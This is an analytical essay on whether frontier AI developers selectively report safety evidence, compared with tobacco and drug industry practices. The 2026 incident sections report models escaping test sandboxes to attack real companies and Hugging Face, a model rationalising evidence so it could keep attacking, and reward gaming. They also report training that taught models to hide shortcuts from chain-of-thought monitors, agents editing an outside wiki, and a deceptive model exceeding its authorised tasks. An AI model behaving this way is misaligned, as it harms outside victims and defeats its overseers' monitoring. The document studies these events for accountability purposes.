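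FAR.AI then tried to measure both halves for four models and reported the results in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). The team had no versions without safeguards, so it used chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but innocent enough for the models to answer. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

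| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Someone who saw only the first column would think that o1 and GPT-4o were equally dangerous, while someone who saw only the second would think that o1 was as harmless as Gemini 1.5 Pro. This demonstration used one set of questions and was not a full safety assessment, but it shows how easily a developer could exploit the choice of which score to publish. It could publish only the refusal rate for a knowledgeable model that refuses well, and only the knowledge score for an ignorant model that refuses badly, though both scores would look bad for a model that is knowledgeable and compliant.

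There is little sign that Anthropic and Google chose which half of the results to publish this way. Anthropic left out results for its protected model, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with few dangerous requests in FAR.AI's test. Google left out results for an unprotected model, though Gemini 1.5 Pro had the least chemistry knowledge of the four models. On this rough evidence, both companies omitted results that would have made them look good. Each was probably following its own habitual view of what a safety test is for.

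Reporting has improved since then. Meta in particular has gone from one sentence to a long report. Meta found that Muse Spark without protections reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that with protections the remaining risk was "moderate or lower". Anthropic and xAI also tested versions without safeguards, and OpenAI gave outside researchers versions of GPT-5.5 that refused less.

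The institute lists no such version for Google. Google concluded that Gemini gives accurate information about dangerous weapons but not complete enough instructions for the critical stages. If Google tested only a protected model, the instructions might have been incomplete because the model was partly refusing, in which case a determined user could get more complete instructions from it.

### Details that readers need to interpret a score

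Even when a developer runs the right test on the right version of a model, a percentage score means little on its own. McCaslin and colleagues therefore consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies and drew up STREAM, a checklist of what a company should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They cite the tobacco industry and the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker obscured data on heart risks, as examples of what they hope to prevent in AI.

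The checklist has 28 items, but at most 23 apply to any one evaluation because some are alternatives, such as one set for tests that people marked and another for tests that software marked. The items include the number of questions, an example question, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Developers should also report how much time staff had to interpret the results before launch, and any notable disagreement about them.

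Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and a June version of Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For most evaluations, two of the researchers scored each item separately, and then all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

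Across all their reports, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 items and fully met eight of those, but no single evaluation came close to 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the companies met the remaining seven items. In particular, they gave no example questions, did not fully explain how they had drawn out the model's abilities, and did not say concretely what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

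Reed and colleagues give three examples of how such gaps affect a reader. In one, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers saw a modest improvement. The same scores look far more alarming beside published scores for human experts, which Reed and colleagues added. The new model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although on one test the experts had answered a harder version, which favours the model.

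OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked them to pick every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format probably hid the improvement because both models were near the highest score it could register.

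The third example is a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. Because none of the questions are public, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts, plan a series of steps or give detailed technical instructions.

These omissions look more like the result of different reporting habits than of companies leaving out the same kind of bad news, even though the information missing from the first two would have made each model look more dangerous. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI had released the o3 report, so OpenAI did not depart from an existing standard. OpenAI also made another biology test harder than the original and explained the change clearly. Google's omission is more suspicious, because at least some of the expert scores were available and OpenAI and Anthropic both included them for the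 virology test. But Google did publish confidence intervals for that test, which the other two left out.

Developers could have good reasons for withholding some of these details. Publishing test questions has known risks, and Reed and colleagues suggest that methods for drawing out a model's abilities might help attackers or be commercially valuable. They recommend that companies black out the sensitive words in an example, or show the details to an independent body that can vouch for them. These reasons don't explain why a company would leave out the number of questions or human experts' scores, which are often in a benchmark's original paper.

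Companies also wrote an exception for trade secrets into their own promises. In the Seoul commitments, they agreed to be open about their safety testing except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself what is disproportionate. The companies also agreed to share what they could not publish with their home governments, which makes Google's silence about government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to excuse.

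Some of the gaps from 2025 have since narrowed. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI compares the model with 19 PhD-level scientists on one biology test and 12 on another. But companies still seldom specify in measurable terms what evidence would change their conclusions. Anthropic decided for two reasons that Opus 4.7 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. The model had not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of progress, which Anthropic tracks with a published index, and the official in charge of the company's safety framework judged that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. The official based this judgement on conversations with staff and observations of their work, which no outsider can repeat.

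Campsie and colleagues write that companies are also hard to compare because they often run different tests, and when they report the same one, they may use different versions, tools or settings. McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies have been found to try several variants of a model on general benchmarks and tune them to score well, and could do something similar with safety tests.

### What the transparency indices measure

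Two indices are meant to summarise this in a grade or score. For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts marked each company on published evidence and its survey answers. For sharing information, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D−. Marks for assessing risks were lower, with a C+ for the top three and an F for DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai.

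The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers topics beyond safety, such as training data and environmental impact. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that its researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies, including xAI, for the first time.

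xAI scored 14, one of the lowest marks in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, it shared no information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. That is no longer accurate. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, finalised their scores before October 2025, and the Grok 4.1 card came out in November.

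Neither index can detect selective release, because both reward companies for the amount and kind of information they disclose, whatever the results. A company that ran 40 tests and published full details of only the 25 with the best results would score well, while a company that published nothing, and so didn't select among its results, would score badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' reports as truthful and often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

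### Allegations that companies suppressed research

Allegations from inside companies describe what happened to particular findings. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked this work. The lawyers reportedly became more involved after 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of harm to teenagers. One of the four, the researcher Jason Sattizahn, said his manager had made him delete the recording of an interview in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality.

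Meta replied that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 its virtual-reality division had received approval for nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent.

The privacy law could justify deleting the recording, but neither the law nor the number of approved studies answers the broader claim that lawyers steered researchers away from awkward findings. A company can approve many studies and still discourage staff from writing down what they find. If the employees are right, this would hide findings more effectively than withholding a finished report, because there would be no report for a court to demand later.

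A second case is a 2020 Meta experiment known internally as Project Mercury. Reuters described it in November 2025 from court filings by American school districts suing Meta. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filings, Meta ended the project and did not publish the result, and one employee worried that the company would look like the tobacco companies if the finding leaked. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed.

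That may be true, but the flaws that Bak-Coleman and colleagues find in short experiments of this kind would mostly hide harm, not create the appearance of it. The main question is whether Meta would have found the same fault in the method if people had felt worse without Facebook. Both cases are about social media and virtual reality, not AI models, but they are still relevant to how far readers should trust a frontier developer's account of its own products. They also come closer to selection by result than anything in the system cards.

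Similar reports about AI research rest mostly on unnamed sources. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and might hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Current and former staff mostly said DeepMind was protecting its commercial lead, which would delay favorable findings as well as unfavorable ones. But one employee said it had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because releasing it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws and said it gives affected companies time to fix them before publishing.

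*Wired* reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI, had told colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that a company putting AI into the world should work on solutions to such problems as well as publish research about them. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a list of the papers its reviewers delayed or rejected, so outsiders can't count how many contained bad news.

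## Why do developers also publish findings that count against them?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published findings that made their own models or methods look bad. Cigarette makers kept their most damaging knowledge in private files, so a simple comparison between the two industries fails on this point. But admitting what others already know shows less candour than admitting a mistake that only a company's own staff saw.

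### Break-ins during safety tests

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The admission was serious, but OpenAI could hardly have avoided it, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Beardslee, in *Episode II*, dates that announcement to about two weeks before July 30, several days before OpenAI's disclosure. In late August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, alongside reports from two independent firms. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

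Outsiders were also the first to know about some later incidents. OpenAI has described how the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of OpenAI's models on July 28, and Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, reported another incident the next day.

Anthropic could more easily have stayed quiet. Two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's staff began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases, and they found three within a day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that all three took place in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with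 Irregular, which ran the test environment.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

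Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on July 27 and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. This makes its disclosure better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, though still imperfect. The victims had traces of the attacks on their own systems, and the news about Hugging Face had given security teams a new reason to look for them. Anthropic also could no longer count on secrecy once it had told the victims. It had the most freedom when deciding whether to search at all and whether to tell them what it found.

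Anthropic published its findings quickly but was slow to look for incidents. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth, from January, that their first search had missed. They then used software to scan about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in September, about eight months after it happened.

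### A correction to the first account

Anthropic's July account was partly reassuring. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up and not in how the models were disposed to behave. It also noted that its newest model had stopped attacking when it recognised its target was real, and took "cautious optimism" from this.

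In September Anthropic withdrew much of that reassurance. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. The newest model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

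The September assessment contains other unflattering results. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. One type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were at risk. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

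Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced the correction at that point, because the company held the records and the models. But it had already agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff, and METR might have reached the same conclusion a few months later. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it arranged this scrutiny itself, but the arrangement also made it riskier to leave the July account uncorrected.

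### Mistakes that only staff could see

Developers sometimes disclose errors that harmed no one and that no outsider saw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes several. In February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, for instance by addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Staff also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make monitoring less reliable.

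By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged problems in over 10% of the tasks it was using. It also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer.

Google reported a related error in October. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which the company penalized the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The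 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring did not have access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Google could therefore have misled readers with a true number, by reporting the 61% fall as evidence that its model was becoming more honest. Few readers could have shown otherwise, but Google published the figures that explained the fall. The admission carried fairly little risk for Google, however, because the run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google sells.

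OpenAI has made similar admissions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures, and it had paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. OpenAI published this on July 20, the day before its statement about Hugging Face, so it may have been preparing readers for worse news. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said tests of its Astra model had found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour. This was awkward to admit because developers rely on reading the chain of thought to supervise their models.

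Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that, according to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI could have given no explanation or blamed a technical delay, and outsiders couldn't have checked without access to the model. But many employees must have known the reason, and journalists were asking. The decision is still better evidence than a statement alone, because giving up a release costs money.

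The table lists the cases roughly in order of how free the company was to keep silent, from least to most.

| What the company disclosed | When it published | Who else knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | July 21 | The victim, which had already announced the intrusion |
| OpenAI's models caused incidents in outside tests | After the testers found them on July 28 and 29 | The testers |
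| Claude models broke into three organisations | July 30 | The victims, though the two Anthropic reached had not noticed |
| Anthropic's first explanation was too mild | September | METR, once its investigation began |
| GPT-6.1 Astra failed alignment tests | Late September | Employees and journalists |
| OpenAI's long-running model failed in new ways | July 20 | Employees |
| Anthropic made errors in training | August 31 | Employees |
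| Google's mistaken penalty made a model hide shortcuts | October | Employees |

### Why a company might do this

Legal duties are the weakest explanation. California's incident-reporting law was already in force, but Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like that summer's. Johnston wants broader laws, so he has an interest in stressing the gaps. Still, if companies published mainly because of the law, they would mostly publish what it lists, in the form it requires. Anthropic's account of its messy training code goes well beyond that. The company may have had other legal reasons to warn the organisations its models had attacked, but it could have done so privately.

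A company might also disclose a problem to avoid a more damaging exposure later. It would then admit what outsiders were likely to discover and keep quiet about the rest. This explanation fits OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face well, and it fits the timing of Anthropic's search. It fits the training errors only if the companies feared that their own employees would reveal them. That fear would be reasonable, since Meta's employees took their complaints to Congress.

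It is hard to tell whether a developer published a finding against itself because it feared exposure or because its staff pressed for publication. An employee who would object to concealment is also the one most likely to reveal it. Managers might publish an error because they share the employee's view of what a scientist owes the public or because they expect a leak, and the document would look the same in either case.

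If researchers follow scientific norms, we would expect them to correct their earlier claims, report comparisons that let others check a conclusion, and share data. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, and Google reported the run without the penalty on reasoning. A company concerned only with its reputation would have had less reason to do either, though it might do both to appear scientific.

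Anthropic also has a stated political aim. In August it called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating the pace of AI development as soon as possible, and said that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination. A company that wants slower development has a reason to show that the dangers are real and that even careful developers can't control them alone. This motive fits Anthropic's September assessment well, because the assessment moves directly from the limits of the company's own testing to its support for pacing. It is a poor explanation for the July account, since a company trying to alarm legislators would not have begun by describing the incidents as mainly an operational failure.

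The most cynical explanation is that a dangerous model is also a powerful one, so a warning about it also advertises it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview in April "fear-based marketing". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* recounts that, after the July disclosure, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrased Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

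The joke fits the July account less well than the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic stressed that its models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped using a previously unknown flaw. An advertiser would not usually volunteer that a competitor's product had done something harder. Advertising explains the disclosure of the training errors even less, since learning that a developer's reviewers ignored correct warnings gives nobody a reason to buy its model.

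### How a warning informs a competitor

A warning that an AI model is powerful can inform rivals as well as customers and investors. In Ding's model, discussed earlier in connection with silence, a verified hazard gives the rival a reason for caution. But it also gives the rival a reason to hurry, because dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so the laboratory that published the finding is probably ahead.

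In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced. The rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory issuing the warning is advanced. If every laboratory with a hazard had to publish, the rival would always speed up, because 70% is above 60%.

When warnings are voluntary, though, laboratories consider how the rival will respond. A warning is worth 4 units to any laboratory, minus the cost of preparing it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 units. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. If the rival sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would warn only when preparation cost less than 1 unit, and less advanced ones only when it cost less than 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only 44% of warnings, so the rival would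 no longer gain by speeding up.

The rival therefore speeds up only some of the time, with a probability of about 61%. At that probability, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 1.8 units by warning, and a less advanced one expects to lose 0.6. The advanced laboratory warns if preparation costs less than about 2.2 units, and the less advanced one warns if it costs less than about 3.4. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival does equally well by hurrying or waiting. Given the same evidence of danger, a laboratory with a preparation cost of 3 units will publish if it is behind and keep quiet if it is ahead.

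In the same model, warnings that double as advertisements can increase the risk of an accident. When a laboratory's only return from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory itself, it warns only if it expects the protection to outweigh the effect of a faster rival. Its warnings then reduce the overall risk. Publicity adds a separate reward, so warnings no longer necessarily reduce that risk. When Ding raises the value of a warning from 4 units to 7, the share of advanced laboratories that warn rises from 18% to 33%, and the share of others from 28% to 50%. But the rival now speeds up after every warning, and warnings raise the probability of an accident by 0.08 percentage points compared with no warnings, whereas at the lower value they reduced it by 0.02 points.

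Ding deliberately leaves direct disclosure out of the model, which is an important omission. A warning in the model reveals progress only indirectly, but Anthropic published Mythos Preview's benchmark results along with its warning, so competitors could read about its abilities directly. There is some evidence that real laboratories respond to news of rivals' progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Reacting to a rumour of progress is not quite the same as reacting to a safety warning, though.

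If Ding is right about the incentive, it should affect the publication of some kinds of bad news more than others. A rival can infer from evidence of a dangerous capability that the model's developer is ahead. It learns little about who is ahead from an account of badly designed training tasks, which may even encourage it to relax. A developer worried mainly about competitors would therefore publish embarrassing mistakes quite freely but be more guarded about dangerous capabilities. Its publications could look self-critical while omitting the findings defenders most need.

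### Why some bad news doesn't imply all of it

Legal duty can't explain most of what Anthropic wrote in August, advertising can't explain why Google disclosed its mistaken penalty, and the companies weren't only admitting what outside investigators had already found. But these cases don't show how much the companies were motivated by scientific norms, staff pressure, or the hope that admitting some faults would make their other claims more believable, because any of these would sometimes lead a company to volunteer an internal error.

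The possible explanations lead to different predictions about what a developer will leave out, but outsiders can rarely check them. One exception came in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their report on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this.

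By then OpenAI had published damaging accounts of other incidents, in its account of the long-running model and its technical report on Hugging Face. But it said nothing about the wiki incident that same summer, so those publications weren't proof of a general policy of openness. OpenAI may have judged the wiki incident too minor to report, or may not have finished investigating it, so the omission doesn't prove that it was hiding bad news.

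Developers can also leave gaps when they are trying to report honestly. In July, Anthropic missed a fourth incident because its search was incomplete, and readers of the July account had no way of knowing that.

The companies mostly described internal problems they had already dealt with. Anthropic had frozen and repaired its training system, OpenAI had paused its long-running model and added monitoring, and Google's error was confined to a small run. A company that admitted only to such problems would have produced much the same list. The exceptions include Astra's less revealing chain of thought and the 30% of simulated runs in which Anthropic's newer models still did something harmful.

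The number of problems a company admits to also doesn't show how much it withholds. A company that publishes nine serious problems has disclosed 90% of them if it found ten, but only 10% if it found ninety, and outsiders would see nine admissions in either case. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said in September that they would set rules for what they report about their models' misbehaviour. Readers could use such rules to notice a missing report only if the rules made clear which incidents qualified and someone outside the company could learn that an incident had happened.

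## Which signs of manufactured ignorance carry over to AI, and which do not?

AI companies most resemble tobacco, oil and drug companies in how much of the evidence about their products they control. The resemblance is weakest in their public arguments, because AI companies seldom tell lawmakers that the danger is unproven. For most other signs of manufactured ignorance, the best evidence either concerns social media or comes from undecided lawsuits.

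### Who draws the parallel

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* uses the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to sort practices by how they affect information about a risk. Some affect whether anyone produces the information, as when a company avoids a study or designs it so that it is unlikely to find harm. Others limit who can see the information, both inside the company and among the public. A company can also make the information seem less credible, or avoid acknowledging the risk.

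These differences affect which remedy would work. A law that protects whistleblowers might bring out a study that lawyers had buried, but it would not help if nobody had run the study. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of policy options include both whistleblower protection and mandatory experiments. Their scheme is a guide to what investigators should look for, and it does not show that AI developers do these things. They write only that developers "may have incentives" to conceal or distort risks.

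Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further, arguing that the manipulation of research on information technology is "already well underway". Their main argument is that technology companies control the data needed to study harm. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers without asking a cigarette company, but only Meta knows what each teenager saw on Instagram, and confidentiality agreements generally bind its researchers. Technology companies also collect this data routinely, so they may come across harms more often than a manufacturer that has to decide to look for them.

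AI developers hold similar records of what their models do, but they may not know what those records contain. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company claims it learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic had records of its own models' break-ins for months before anyone searched for them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also take most of their examples from Meta and sometimes simplify the history. For example, they write that Exxon chose not to disclose its climate findings, although its scientists published similar findings in journals.

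In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) study how companies gain influence over the rules and officials that are supposed to restrain them. They list 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, funding research and retaliating against whistleblowers, and find 249 instances in 100 news articles. They caution that the study does not measure how much capture occurs.

That caution is important because the count depends heavily on which articles the team read. The team took 25 articles from a collection its own experts had put together, and found lobbying in ten. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search, and only about two involved lobbying. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common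 for 35. Many of the 249 instances, such as breaches of copyright law or officials owning shares in companies they regulate, have little to do with ignorance about safety.

The comparison with tobacco has also reached policymakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers know the most about their models' risks. It argues that transparency alone is not enough, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when evidence was available.

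### The nine signs compared

| Sign | Historical evidence | Best AI evidence | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge that contradicts public statements | Tobacco companies' files; Exxon's memos and forecasts | California's unproven claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Unknown |
| Buried research | Tobacco files that courts and whistleblowers released | Meta employees' allegations; mostly anonymous accounts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Partly |
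| Selective publishing | The FDA's list of antidepressant trials | Gaps in safety reports, but no list of tests to check them against | Unknown |
| Biased design | Drug trials that used only a placebo for comparison | Experiments on how scoring methods change results; Meta's undisclosed changes during a study | Partly |
| Funding of sympathetic academics | A count of passive-smoking reviews by authors with tobacco ties | Widespread funding, but no similar count of conclusions | Partly |
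| Distraction research | Tobacco grants for work on other causes of disease | Meta's research on the role of users' own behaviour | Unknown |
| Obstruction of independent study | Drug trial results that outsiders could get only from the regulator | Withdrawn access to social media data; little access to unreleased models | Carries over |
| Demands for more proof before regulation | Tobacco companies' statements; Mobil's advertorials | News reports in which companies mostly object on other grounds | Mostly does not |
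| Attacks on critics | Studies that list threats among tobacco companies' tactics | X's lawsuit against a research group; Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru | Partly |

### Control over access and methods

Researchers could once download large amounts of data from social media companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how the companies withdrew much of this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers relied on, and X told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. Researchers who keep their access must usually delete any post the company has removed, so their studies underestimate how much harmful material users saw.

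A company can also steer research through the access it grants. In one collaboration, Meta agreed to give four outside laboratories data about teenage users, but not the posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had already found that the posts might matter. Content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta may have withheld the posts to protect the teenagers' privacy, but without them the laboratories can't investigate a harm that Meta's own researchers had reason to suspect.

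AI developers have almost complete control over research on unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal records, but less over research on released models, which anyone can test. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding some information, but if the allegations are true, even a state with subpoena powers has not been able to find out what happened.

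The evidence of biased design is weaker. Gringras showed that the choice of scoring method can reverse a safety finding, but nobody has shown that a frontier developer chose a method to get that result. The clearest documented problem again involves Meta, in its studies of the 2020 US election with outside academics. The researchers had publicly recorded their plans beforehand, but during the study, 63 temporary measures introduced by Meta reduced the amount of harmful content on the platform. The team did not disclose these measures when it published, so the journal's reviewers did not know about them.

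Meta had good reason to limit harmful content around an election, even if this affected the research. An AI developer could similarly mislead readers, intentionally or not, by testing a model with stricter filters than its customers get.

### Research that nobody outside has seen

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks from Meta probably indicate a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may be right, but whistleblowers choose documents because they are damaging, so outsiders can't treat leaks as a random sample. For AI models, the evidence is mainly anonymous accounts of blocked or discouraged papers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those accounts are enough for a partial match with the tobacco record, though nobody outside the companies has seen the papers.

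Selective publishing is even harder to establish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that banning key accounts had substantially reduced hate speech. Facebook had struggled with hate speech since it began and had presumably tried other measures, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company about one that failed. They think the paper more likely describes Facebook's first success than its first attempt. This is a reasonable guess, but they have no list of attempts to check it against.

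*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, has the same limitation. It examined more than 7,800 reports about AI that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Few of these companies train frontier models. The companies may have left out bad news, or they may have had more good news to report. Turner and colleagues could separate these two explanations for antidepressants because they had the FDA's record of every trial, but outsiders have no such record of AI developers' tests.

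### Paying for research and choosing its subject

Technology companies pay for a great deal of academic work. Birhane and colleagues describe sponsored doctorates, joint grants and professors who also draw a company salary. The companies also sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one where Birhane and colleagues presented their paper.

Such funding can bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. A company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce results that favour it, and doesn't interfere with their work. The money can help them publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge other people's work. Drug companies did this with scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective.

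Readers can take industry funding into account only if they know about it. Meta's research website lists more than a thousand people whom the company has funded, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its support. They blame loose disclosure norms and do not accuse the researchers of hiding anything. The figures suggest that researchers under-report Meta's funding, but do not show by how much, because one is a count of people and the other a count of papers.

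It is unclear whether developers' money has changed what researchers conclude about AI safety. Barnes and Bero answered this question for passive smoking by comparing reviews from authors with and without industry ties. No one seems to have made the same comparison for frontier AI, and the result would be hard to predict because developers also pay people to find faults in their models.

Distraction research is a similarly uncertain sign. Coca-Cola funded studies that linked obesity to lack of exercise, which may be a real cause but draws attention away from the company's sugary drinks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a parallel in a Meta study that attributed polarization more to users than to the company's algorithm. More recent industry research attributes some of social media's bad effects to people's negative beliefs about it.

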